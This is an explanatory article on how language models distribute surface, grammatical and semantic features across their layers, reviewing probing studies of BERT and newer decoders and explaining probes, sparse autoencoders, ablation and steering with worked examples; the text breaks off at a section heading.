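# How language models arrange surface and abstract features across their layers

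## What does it mean to say that a layer encodes a feature?

A transformer language model is a neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers, changes those numbers in a series of steps called layers, and converts the result into a prediction, usually of the next word. According to a widely repeated claim, early layers hold surface features, such as which words occur and how they fit together grammatically, while deeper layers hold abstract ones, such as the argument a text makes or the politics behind it. The best-known version of this claim comes from studies of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "hold" means, because researchers have used the word, along with "encode" and "represent", for several quite different findings.

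### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one: a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then changes every token's vector in two steps. An attention block mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so the old value stays in the sum:

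$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is one token's vector after $l$ layers. The order of the additions matters because the feed-forward block takes as input the sum of the vector and the attention output (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

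Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) unrolls the update rule to show that the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every block so far. Early information can therefore last. Suppose the stream is two numbers, (3, 0), and the 3 records that the token is a plural noun. If a later block adds (0, 2), the stream becomes (3, 2), which still contains the 3. The plural information disappears only if some block adds something like (−3, 0). Elhage and colleagues saw tentative signs of such erasing in some feed-forward neurons, whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they may read a signal and write out its negative. However, the models they analyzed in detail had at most two layers and no feed-forward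 blocks.

A block at layer 30 cannot read layer 3's output separately. It receives only the sum of all earlier outputs, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, so layer 3's contribution has to survive every addition in between. The stream also has limited room. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the blocks below have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Some blocks seem to partly get around these limits by writing a feature into a subspace of only a few dimensions, from which later layers read it. *Talking Heads* describes this mechanism in two language models. Some newer designs replace the plain sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), for example, builds on models that learn how much of each earlier output to pass to each block.

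Transformers come in two main families. In an encoder model such as BERT, every token draws on the whole text. In a decoder model such as GPT or Llama, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token. This restriction holds at every layer, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. A researcher who wants one vector for a whole text has to choose which tokens to take it from, and this choice, called pooling, can skew the results. BERT also rescales the stream itself after each addition, while newer models rescale only the copy that goes into a block, so the sum above fits GPT-style models better than it fits BERT.

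Models also differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. For example, layer 8 of 80 has a relative depth of 0.1.

### The levels of language

We can describe the sentence "Landlords raised rents again, so the city must cap them" at seven levels, roughly from concrete to abstract.

| Level | What the sentence shows |
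|---|---|
| Surface form and word identity | Ten words, one of which is "rents" |
| Inflection | "Raised" is in the past tense; "landlords" and "rents" are plural |
| Syntax | "Landlords" is the subject of "raised"; "so" joins two clauses |
| Word meaning | "Cap" means "limit" and has nothing to do with hats |
| Discourse | "Them" refers to the rents; the second clause gives a consequence of the first |
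| Rhetoric and argument | A premise (rents keep rising) supports a conclusion (the city must act), on the unstated assumption that cities ought to stop such rises |
| Ideology | Support for rent control, usually a left-wing position |

People invented these categories to describe language, and nothing guarantees that a network trained to predict words will organize its numbers the same way. People also disagree about where the borders lie, and verb tense is the standard example. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten test tasks, later widely used under the name SentEval, covering surface, syntactic and semantic (meaning-related) features. They put tense in the semantic group, along with the number of the subject and of the object, because a model that treats each word as an indivisible unit has no access to the "-ed" in "raised" and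 must infer the past tense from what the sentence describes. They acknowledged that the border between the syntactic and semantic tasks was "somewhat arbitrary".

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, which disputes the layer-order claim, Niu, Lu and Penn agree with a reviewer that tense and number arguably belong to syntax or morphology, the study of word forms. *RuSentEval* (2021), a Russian counterpart to SentEval, lists tense among its semantic tasks but calls it a morphosyntactic feature. *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (2022) classifies SentEval's subject-number task as morphology.

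The critics have the better case, at least for transformers. BERT often splits a verb and gives the ending its own token, so the original reason for classifying tense as semantic no longer applies. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) found that tense could be recovered at every layer of BERT with accuracy above 0.82, and that verb endings such as "-ed" had a strong influence throughout. Even in the 2018 experiments, a classifier that looked only at which words a sentence contained got the tense right 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its task was easier because the tense in question was also the majority tense of the whole sentence in 95.2% of the English test sentences. Three of SentEval's five semantic tasks test tense or number, so reclassifying them can change what a finding about where "semantic" features sit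 means, even if the data stay the same.

### Instruments

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, the vectors inside it, while the model stays frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Suppose that vectors have just two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that four verbs have these activations: "raised" (3, 3), "capped" (1, 0), "raises" (2, 5) and "caps" (0, 2). No cut-off on either number alone separates past from present. The combination $2x_1 - x_2$ does separate them, giving 3 and 2 for the past forms and −1 and −2 for the present ones, so tense is linearly readable from these activations.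 A logistic function turns those scores into probabilities of past tense of 0.95, 0.88, 0.27 and 0.12.

A probe measures how easily a property can be read from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot add information about the input. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last point they measured, because the deeper layers had put the information into a form that was easier to read. In a language model, a single token's vector can gain information from other tokens through attention, but the vectors for the whole text together cannot gain information about the input. A probe may also succeed by learning the task on its own, so careful studies compare its performance with that on a control task, such as predicting shuffled labels.

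Many studies report a probe's success as an AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. We can add a fifth verb to the four, the past-tense "cut", which looks just like the present form, and give it a score of −1.5. The three past forms and two present forms then make six past-present pairs. The past form scores higher in five of them ("cut" scores below "raises"), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which helps when one class is much rarer than the other.

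A probe finds only what the researcher has labels for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs none. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, and the dictionary holds far more directions than the activation has dimensions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of its first half:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

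Here $x$ is the activation, $W_{enc}$, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so $c$ lists how strongly each dictionary direction is switched on. The second half adds up the directions in those strengths to rebuild $x$. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and strengths above zero, and the second penalty keeps most directions off. With a dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (3, 3) becomes three times the last direction, with the other two off. Each direction is an SAE feature, which researchers name afterwards from the texts that switch it on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, learning to rebuild activations will not reliably separate them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple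 linear methods at probing tasks.

Unlike probes and SAEs, which only observe activations, ablation changes them. It removes a direction from the activation and lets the remaining layers run, to see whether the output changes. For "raised" at (3, 3), the part that lies along the tense direction (2, −1) is (1.2, −0.6). Subtracting it leaves (1.8, 3.6), for which the probe's score is 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish past from present. If the model still continues the text as before, it was not relying on that direction at that point. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing, an early version of this test, with the finding that a probe's accuracy need not track a property's importance to the task.

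Steering adds a direction to a vector, whereas ablation removes one. The vector for "raises" is (2, 5), with a score of −1. Adding (2, −1) moves it to (4, 4), with a score of 4, which the probe reads as past tense. If the model then continues with "last year" where it would have written "every year", the direction affects the output. In activation patching, a related method, the researcher takes a vector, or the difference between two vectors, from a run on one text and inserts it into a run on another. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so good experiments also test a random direction of the same length for comparison.

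### Four claims in one word

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognising the intent of drones, gives formal definitions that also work well for language models. A representation encodes a property if it carries more than some minimal amount of information about it. The property is decodable if a readout from a stated family, such as linear probes, can recover it. A classifier uses the property if changing the property changes the output, and the paper proves that a property can be decodable without being used. By the first definition, the layers of a language model encode nearly everything about a text from the start, so it is almost uninformative to say that a feature is encoded in layer 5.

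Saying that a layer "encodes" a feature is too vague for claims about depth, which come in four forms. A feature is first readable at the layer where a probe starts to succeed, and most readable where the probe performs best. It is dominant where it accounts for more of the activations than other features do, and used where the model's output depends on it.

An invented five-layer decoder shows how much these can differ. The feature is a text's stance, for or against rent control, and all the numbers are for the last token's vector just after each layer. A curve of such numbers across the layers is called a layer profile.

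| Layer | Probe AUC for stance | Variation due to stance | Variation due to word identity | Next words that change after ablation of stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | under 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2% | 45% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5% | 35% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 12% | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 25% | 15% | 4% |

Stance can correctly be placed at layer 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on what "encodes" means. A probe can first read stance at layer 2 if the threshold is an AUC of 0.70, or at layer 3 if it is 0.80, and nothing in the model determines which threshold is right. Stance is most readable at layer 3, even though it accounts for only 5% of the variation there, because a probe can pick out a weak signal among many others. It accounts for more variation than word identity only at layer 5. The model uses stance at layer 4. Ablating it at layer 3 has almost no effect, because attention in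 layer 4 retrieves it again from earlier tokens, and ablating it after layer 5 is too late, because the last blocks have already turned it into a choice of word.

Gaps this wide occur in real models. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, with speakers at four levels of expertise who never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level did best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. Patching showed nearly the opposite pattern. On a scale where 1 means that the inserted difference in expertise reaches the last layer in full, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. The study covers one model and a small synthetic corpus, and its main measure at the last layer was itself a probe, though late patches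 also changed about a third of the model's five most likely next tokens.

A probe can do equally well at every layer, in which case its accuracy doesn't single out any of them. In a test on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe reached its ceiling at every layer because the two tasks it had to tell apart used different vocabulary, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A low probe score also doesn't rule out that the model uses a feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects and found that patching certain middle-layer vectors flipped the model's answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them.

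## Where did the idea of a layer order come from, and did the first evidence support it?

The idea of a layer order is older than BERT. Researchers already knew that image classifiers build a hierarchy of features from layer to layer, and in 2018 several groups looked for a similar hierarchy in networks that process text.

### Recurrent networks and ELMo

Most of those networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word vectors that don't depend on context. Two earlier systems had passed only their top layer to the program that did the task, such as answering questions. ELMo passed on a weighted sum of all three layers, with weights learned separately for each task.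 On three tasks, the weighted sum scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than the top layer alone. The proposed explanation was that the two recurrent layers specialised, with the lower one good for tagging parts of speech and the upper one good for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word. Earlier work on a two-layer translation network had also found that the lower layer was better for parts of speech. However, comparing only two layers could not show much about an order.

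Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, probed four depths in each of four recurrent networks. For every word, the probe had to predict the part of speech and the labels of the three phrases around it, from the innermost outwards. In "Landlords raised rents", "rents" is a noun inside a noun phrase, which sits inside a verb phrase, which sits inside a sentence. In a network trained to label semantic roles (who did what to whom), the probe did best at layer 1 for part of speech, layer 2 for the innermost phrase and layer 3 for the two outer ones. In a translation network, the best layers for the same tasks were 1, 3, 4 and 4. The language model, which was the network most like today's models, gave the weakest support for an order. Its best layer was 2 for both part of speech and the innermost phrase, and Blevins and colleagues write that it peaked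 at layer 2 on the phrase tasks generally. On a separate test of whether two words are grammatically linked, the probe did best one layer later.

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from the ELMo group, tested whether the pattern depended on the type of network. It compared a recurrent model with four layers, a transformer with six and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words, with 16. A linear probe for part of speech did best at layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. In every model, the best layer for phrase structure was the same or higher. The best layer for coreference, here meaning finding the noun a pronoun refers to, was near the top, at or above the best layer for phrase structure. The coreference test was a simple one that picked the noun whose vector was most similar to an adjusted version of the pronoun's vector.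 It was right 52% to 57% of the time at the best layers, compared with 47% for always choosing the first noun in the sentence that agreed in number.

Peters and colleagues explained this order by distance. Labeling a phrase takes more context than tagging a single word, and a pronoun often refers to something even further away. Later accounts often treated this as the same thing as an order from concrete to abstract, but the two differ, since a pronoun's referent may be distant without being especially abstract.

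### Ten tasks on BERT-base

The best-known statement of the claim for BERT is in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019). They ran the ten SentEval tasks on each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. The probe received one vector per sentence, taken from a marker token at the start of every text. The scores below are accuracies in per cent.

| Task: what the probe must predict | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
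|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which word from a list occurs | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | Syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
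| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses have changed places | Semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

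Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT keeps surface information in its lowest layers, syntax in the middle ones and meaning in the highest. The data fit the claim about surface information well, since both surface tasks peak by layer 4 and lose more than 20 points in higher layers. They fit the rest much less well, because the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peak at those same layers. Only the replaced-word task peaks at the top. Some of the peaks are also very slight. Tense scores highest at layer 9, but its score stays between 89.7 and 90.0 from layer 6 to layer 11, so a different random start for the probe could easily have moved the peak.

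They also ran all ten tasks on a copy of BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the random copy was 21 points better than the trained one at predicting sentence length. They suggested that training fills the upper layers with more complex information, displacing simple facts such as sentence length.

Two other experiments in the same paper complicate the three-level picture. One clustered the vectors of about 3,000 phrases and measured how well the clusters matched the types of phrase, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was best at layer 1 (0.38) and fell to 0.19 at layer 12. Phrase type is a syntactic property, so by this measure syntax is clearest in the lowest layers. The conflict may come from the choice of vector. The clustering used the phrase's first and last tokens, whereas the ten tasks used a marker token that gets its information about the sentence through attention, which takes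 several layers.

The other experiment tested agreement between subject and verb. In "The rents in the city are high", the singular noun "city" stands between the plural subject and its verb, and a reader who looked only at the nearest noun would expect "is". The researchers hid the verb and had a probe predict whether it was singular or plural from the vector at that position. When no such noun intervened, the probe was right 90.9% of the time at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8. With one intervening noun, it scored 40.4% at layer 1, worse than guessing, and 75.7% at layer 8. With four, it never passed 49%, and its best layer was 9. The probe predicts the same feature in all these sentences, but the feature is harder to work out in some of them, and those need more layers. A late peak can therefore mean that a task is difficult, even if the feature isn't abstract.

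### Eight tasks and two averages

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The pipeline in the title is an older design for language software, which tags parts of speech, then parses the sentence, finds the names, works out who did what to whom, and finally resolves coreference. (In the view of Niu and colleagues, this is a rather naive history, since the pioneers of machine translation tried to carry ambiguities forward instead of settling them stage by stage.)

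The main experiments used BERT-large, which has 24 layers. The probe received only the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicted a label. Given the vectors for "landlords" and "raised", for instance, the correct label was that the landlords did the raising. The eight tasks covered parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, types of named entity, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles (finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose) and relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect. All eight tasks used the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds.

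To place each task in the network, Tenney and colleagues used two averages. For the centre of gravity, a probe reads a weighted sum of all the layers, as in ELMo, from the word vectors at layer 0 up to layer 24. It learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which add up to 1, while it learns the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{24} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

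For the expected layer, they trained 25 probes per task. Probe 0 sees only the word vectors, probe 1 sees layers 0 and 1, and so on until probe 24 sees everything. The gain at layer $\ell$ is the improvement over the probe before it, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by the gains:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

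Both numbers can mislead because they are averages, and very different distributions across layers can have the same average. Suppose a probe's score rises from 60 to 84, gaining one point at each of 24 layers. The expected layer is then (1 + 2 + … + 24)/24 = 300/24 = 12.5, although layers 12 and 13 contribute no more than any other layer. A feature with half its gain at layer 12 and half at layer 13 also has an expected layer of 12.5, and so does one with half at layer 1 and half at layer 24. The paper therefore also reports how far each task's weights and gains are from uniform.

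Tenney and colleagues saw a consistent order on both averages: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles, and coreference. BERT-base showed roughly the same order at about the same relative depths. But their own qualifications considerably weaken the simple version of the claim.

Semantic information was mostly spread across the whole network. For proto-roles and noun relations, the learned layer weights were close to uniform, and the gains came gradually over nearly all the layers. It was unclear whether BERT represents these features badly or whether meaning is harder to locate in particular layers.

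The two averages also pointed to different parts of the network. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, so a probe could label most examples correctly very early, perhaps using shallow statistical cues. The learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. This difference makes sense if we distinguish between meanings of "encoded". The expected layer roughly measures where a feature is first readable, averaged over examples, while the weights more closely reflect where it is most readable.

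Individual sentences did not always follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a sports team that lost badly. A poster by Tenney and colleagues shows that by layer 2 or 3, probes of the 12-layer model had labelled "toronto" as the thing that somebody smoked. They changed its type from a place to an organisation over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role therefore came before the entity type, the reverse of the pipeline's order. The example comes from a search for ambiguous sentences, so we can't infer from it how common such reversals are. Most words need little revision, and 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

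### The order under statistical tests

Both 2019 papers based the order on visual inspection of tables and graphs. In 2022 Niu and colleagues tested it. For Jawahar's data they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares tasks in pairs. A pair counts for the order if the task from the supposedly higher group peaks at a deeper layer than the other task, and against it if that task peaks at a shallower layer.

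We can redo the calculation from the table above. The ten tasks form 45 pairs, of which 31 combine tasks from different groups and 40 combine tasks with different best layers. Of the 31 pairs, 24 fit the order, three contradict it and four are ties, so

$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{31 \times 40}} = 0.596$$

This is a moderate correlation, but 16 of the 24 pairs that fit include a surface task. Without the surface tasks, eight pairs fit, three contradict the order and four are ties, and the correlation falls to

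$$\tau = \frac{8 - 3}{\sqrt{15 \times 23}} = 0.269$$

When Niu and colleagues required each task to have a different layer and chose the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, the two figures were 0.455 and 0.049.

They then repeated the ten tasks with their own probe, GridLoc. At each layer of BERT-base, GridLoc learns how much weight to give each token and combines the tokens accordingly. It then learns how much weight to give each layer, and a classifier makes its prediction from the result. The weights can differ between sentences, whereas Tenney's probes used one fixed set for every sentence. They trained GridLoc from 20 random starting points (seeds) for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, and recorded which layer ranked highest after each epoch. Over these 600 results per task, τ was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

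The 600 results are not fully independent, because each training run produced 30 of them. They also include early epochs in which the probe had hardly learned anything. In one run shown in the paper, the weights took about 15 epochs to settle. Noise from these early epochs would pull a correlation towards zero. Still, the result follows the same pattern as the one from Jawahar's table, which came from a different kind of probe.

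For the task about swapped neighbours, the layer with the most weight also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. The weights on tokens were much steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, the probe generally put the most weight on the same token at every layer. That token usually made linguistic sense, such as the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. For these tasks, the information is easier to locate by word than by layer.

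Tree depth was the exception. For this task, the probe gave the most weight to different word classes at different layers: prepositions at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues could not explain how this relates to tree depth, but they point out that it doesn't fit the pipeline, since the word classes separate by layer even though they belong to the same linguistic level.

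### Why an average layer is hard to interpret

Tenney's data gave mixed support for the pipeline order. Across the eight tasks, that order correlated only weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44) but very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005). Niu and colleagues reject the expected-layer result for two main reasons.

One problem with averaging layer numbers is that they are ordinal. They give the order of the layers but not the distance between them, while an average treats all the gaps as equal. This assumption can change which feature appears to come first. Suppose that all of feature A's gain comes at layer 10, while half of feature B's comes at layer 1 and half at layer 18. B has the lower average, or expected layer, at 9.5 against 10. If we instead number the layers by their squares, which keeps them in the same order, A gets 100 and B gets 162.5, so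 B comes later. Layer numbers do count processing steps, but those steps need not do equal amounts of work, and the conclusion that B comes earlier depends on assuming that they do.

The other reason is that the expected layer depends on how widely the gains are spread, as well as how deep they peak. By their reading of Tenney's graphs, the gains peaked within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. A higher expected layer then comes mainly from the long tail of smaller gains. If a task makes 80% of its gain at layer 1 and the rest evenly over layers 2 to 24, its expected layer is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.4. If it makes only 40% at layer 1, its expected layer is 8.2, so it looks much deeper even though the peak is still at layer 1. In the actual data, how evenly the gains were spread correlated with the pipeline order nearly as strongly as the expected layer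 did (r = −0.869, where a negative sign means that the later stages were more evenly spread). Spread also correlated closely with the difficulty of the task.

Some gains were negative because a probe occasionally did worse after it received another layer. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which the probe learns accidental patterns in its training data. Negative gains can even put the expected layer below the bottom of the network. In an extreme invented case, a gain of 12 points at layer 1 and a loss of 2 at layer 24 produce an expected layer of (12 − 48)/10 = −3.6.

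As an alternative, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by the size of their gains and measured, for each task, how closely that ranking followed the order of the layers. This measure uses layer numbers only as an order. The results still correlated strongly with the pipeline (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), though less strongly than spread did. Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is "at best, inconclusive", and that it fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread most evenly.

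I think the evidence for the pipeline is "inconclusive", but the data don't favour the stripes either. With eight tasks, the gap between −0.793 and −0.869 is far too small to show which explanation is better. Tenney's paper also gave the gains only as unlabelled bars, so the reanalysis had to use their apparent ranking. It also used Pearson's r, which treats the eight places in the pipeline as evenly spaced and so is open to the same objection as averaging layer numbers.

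### Parts of speech across the layers

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found that even a single task can be spread over many layers when models process Dutch. They applied Tenney's method to BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and to multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both models have 12 layers. Four tasks (parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference) appeared in roughly the familiar order. For every task, the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model, so a task's position depends partly on training, even when the number of layers is the same.

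They then examined parts of speech more closely, using a separate probe for each layer of each model, including layer 0. All 26 probes were right for 85% of the test words. On the remaining 1,720 words, scores followed different curves for different word classes, and the overall peak, somewhere in layers 5 to 9, was a blend of these curves. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, which rarely gain new members, rose for about six layers and then mostly stayed level. Scores for verbs kept improving through more layers than scores for nouns. Scores for adjectives and adverbs declined in the later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives much more often in the upper half of the network than in the lower.

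The probes tagged some words correctly in early layers, incorrectly in middle layers, and correctly again in later ones. In BERTje, they first tagged "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective, which is correct, then mistook it for a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and got it right again above layer 9. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the middle layers had grouped the word by its meaning, which resembles that of a name. They recommend combining several layers rather than picking a single best one.

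### What survives

The evidence best supports the separation of surface features from the rest. This separation appears in Jawahar's scores and the GridLoc results, but both come from only two surface tasks and the same model.

The case for separating syntax from semantics depends heavily on how the tasks are labelled. The tense task and the two number tasks arguably belong with grammar. If we move them into the syntactic group, the correlation in Jawahar's data without the surface tasks rises from 0.269 to 0.60, which favours the original claim. But the semantic group then contains only two tasks, the replaced word and the swapped clauses, and both involve detecting whether a sentence has been altered. So does the swapped-neighbours task, which counts as syntactic and also peaks late, at layer 9. The late peaks could therefore reflect either meaning or the difficulty of detecting an altered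 sentence, and ten tasks aren't enough to tell which.

Tenney's data support a weaker claim, that probes for more semantic tasks keep improving for longer as layers are added. This may be because the information is deeper, more spread out or harder to extract, and part of the effect may come from the probes' own learning.

All these results concern what a probe can read. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removed information from BERT and found a partly different order. Part of speech mattered most to word prediction at layer 11, although probes could read it easily at every layer.

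For named entities, *Amnesic Probing* agreed better with the pipeline, since the last layers mattered much more than the early ones. The studies also covered a narrow range of transformers. All were versions of BERT with 12 or 24 layers, except the small one that Peters and colleagues built, so later work had to test whether larger decoder models follow the same order.

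## Does the order hold in current language models?

Since the BERT studies, researchers have probed decoder models with up to 80 layers, and the order holds only in part. Word identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers, and in a small decoder, readability peaks in an earlier layer for the properties of single objects than for the relations between objects. But inflection is readable at every depth, and in the 80-layer model the readability of relations peaks twice.

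### Words and their endings

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. The version published in July 2026 covers 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder with about seven billion learned weights. The texts are in English, Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish. A probe had to predict either a word's dictionary form or its inflection from that word's vector. For "raised", these are "raise" and past tense.

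Linear probes recovered inflection at every depth in all six languages. They recovered the dictionary form best in the early layers and less well as depth increased. These results about where features are readable support the old claim about word identity but give no reason to assign inflection to any particular depth.

To check for memorisation, Li and Subramani also trained probes on random labels and subtracted their accuracy from that of the probes trained on real labels. This difference, called selectivity, was high for inflection and low for dictionary forms. But low selectivity doesn't show that word identity is missing from the activations. To label "raised" as "raise", a probe has to learn which vectors belong to which word, and it needs much the same knowledge to give "raised" a random label.

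Selectivity for inflection also tended to rise with depth, but this could be because word identity fades rather than because inflection becomes clearer. In such tests, each word usually keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so predicting that label depends on identifying the word. At an early layer, a probe might score 0.95 on the real labels and 0.60 on the random ones, a selectivity of 0.35. If it scores 0.95 and 0.40 at a late layer, selectivity rises to 0.55 even though inflection is no easier to read.

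Word identity might also remain in deep layers in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. To test this, Li and Subramani also trained a non-linear probe, a small neural network with 64 hidden units. It was sometimes more accurate than the linear probe on dictionary forms, but its selectivity was usually no higher, so much of the extra accuracy probably came from memorising. In Turkish, however, the non-linear probe had the higher selectivity in several model families, especially for dictionary forms. Turkish can stack several endings on one stem ("evlerimizde" means "in our houses"), which may make the stem harder to recover with a weighted sum.

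Li and Subramani also probed two decoders, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, at many points during training. Inflection became readable early and stayed readable. Dictionary forms were easier to read early in each model's training than later. Training therefore causes part of the loss of word identity, and passing a vector through many layers doesn't explain all of it.

Li and Subramani also added a direction for an inflection, such as past tense, to a word's activation. In most models, this changed the inflection predicted by the probe at least 98% of the time. They did not check whether the model's own output changed, so the experiment does not test whether the model uses that direction.

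Their data also show why it is hard to identify a layer's dominant feature. In the middle layers of some models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variation between activations. This happens because a few values in the activations are extremely large, reaching about 8,000 in that model, compared with 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B. A linguistic feature can therefore account for very little of the variation in such a layer and still be easy to read from the activations.

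### Syntax

One version of Li and Subramani's abstract reported eight tasks on the 25 models, with syntax in the early layers, meaning in the middle and discourse in the late ones, much as Tenney and colleagues had found in BERT. The published paper covers only dictionary forms and inflection, and its abstract no longer reports this order. It therefore has no scores that test whether the full order holds in modern decoders.

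The evidence on syntax alone is broader. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was most readable, and the most common location was the middle layers. The studies usually described syntax as stronger there, not as absent from other layers. They also drew the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places, so their combined results locate syntax only roughly.

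He and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2, an early decoder, using pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. Li and Subramani cite their finding that the model captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers, while *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that grammatical features are spread through all the layers and vary with the complexity of the sentence. Both accounts can be true if syntax becomes readable early and stays readable in later layers. He and colleagues also found inflection harder to read than pure syntax, though we would expect the opposite if more abstract features were harder to extract.

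### Word senses

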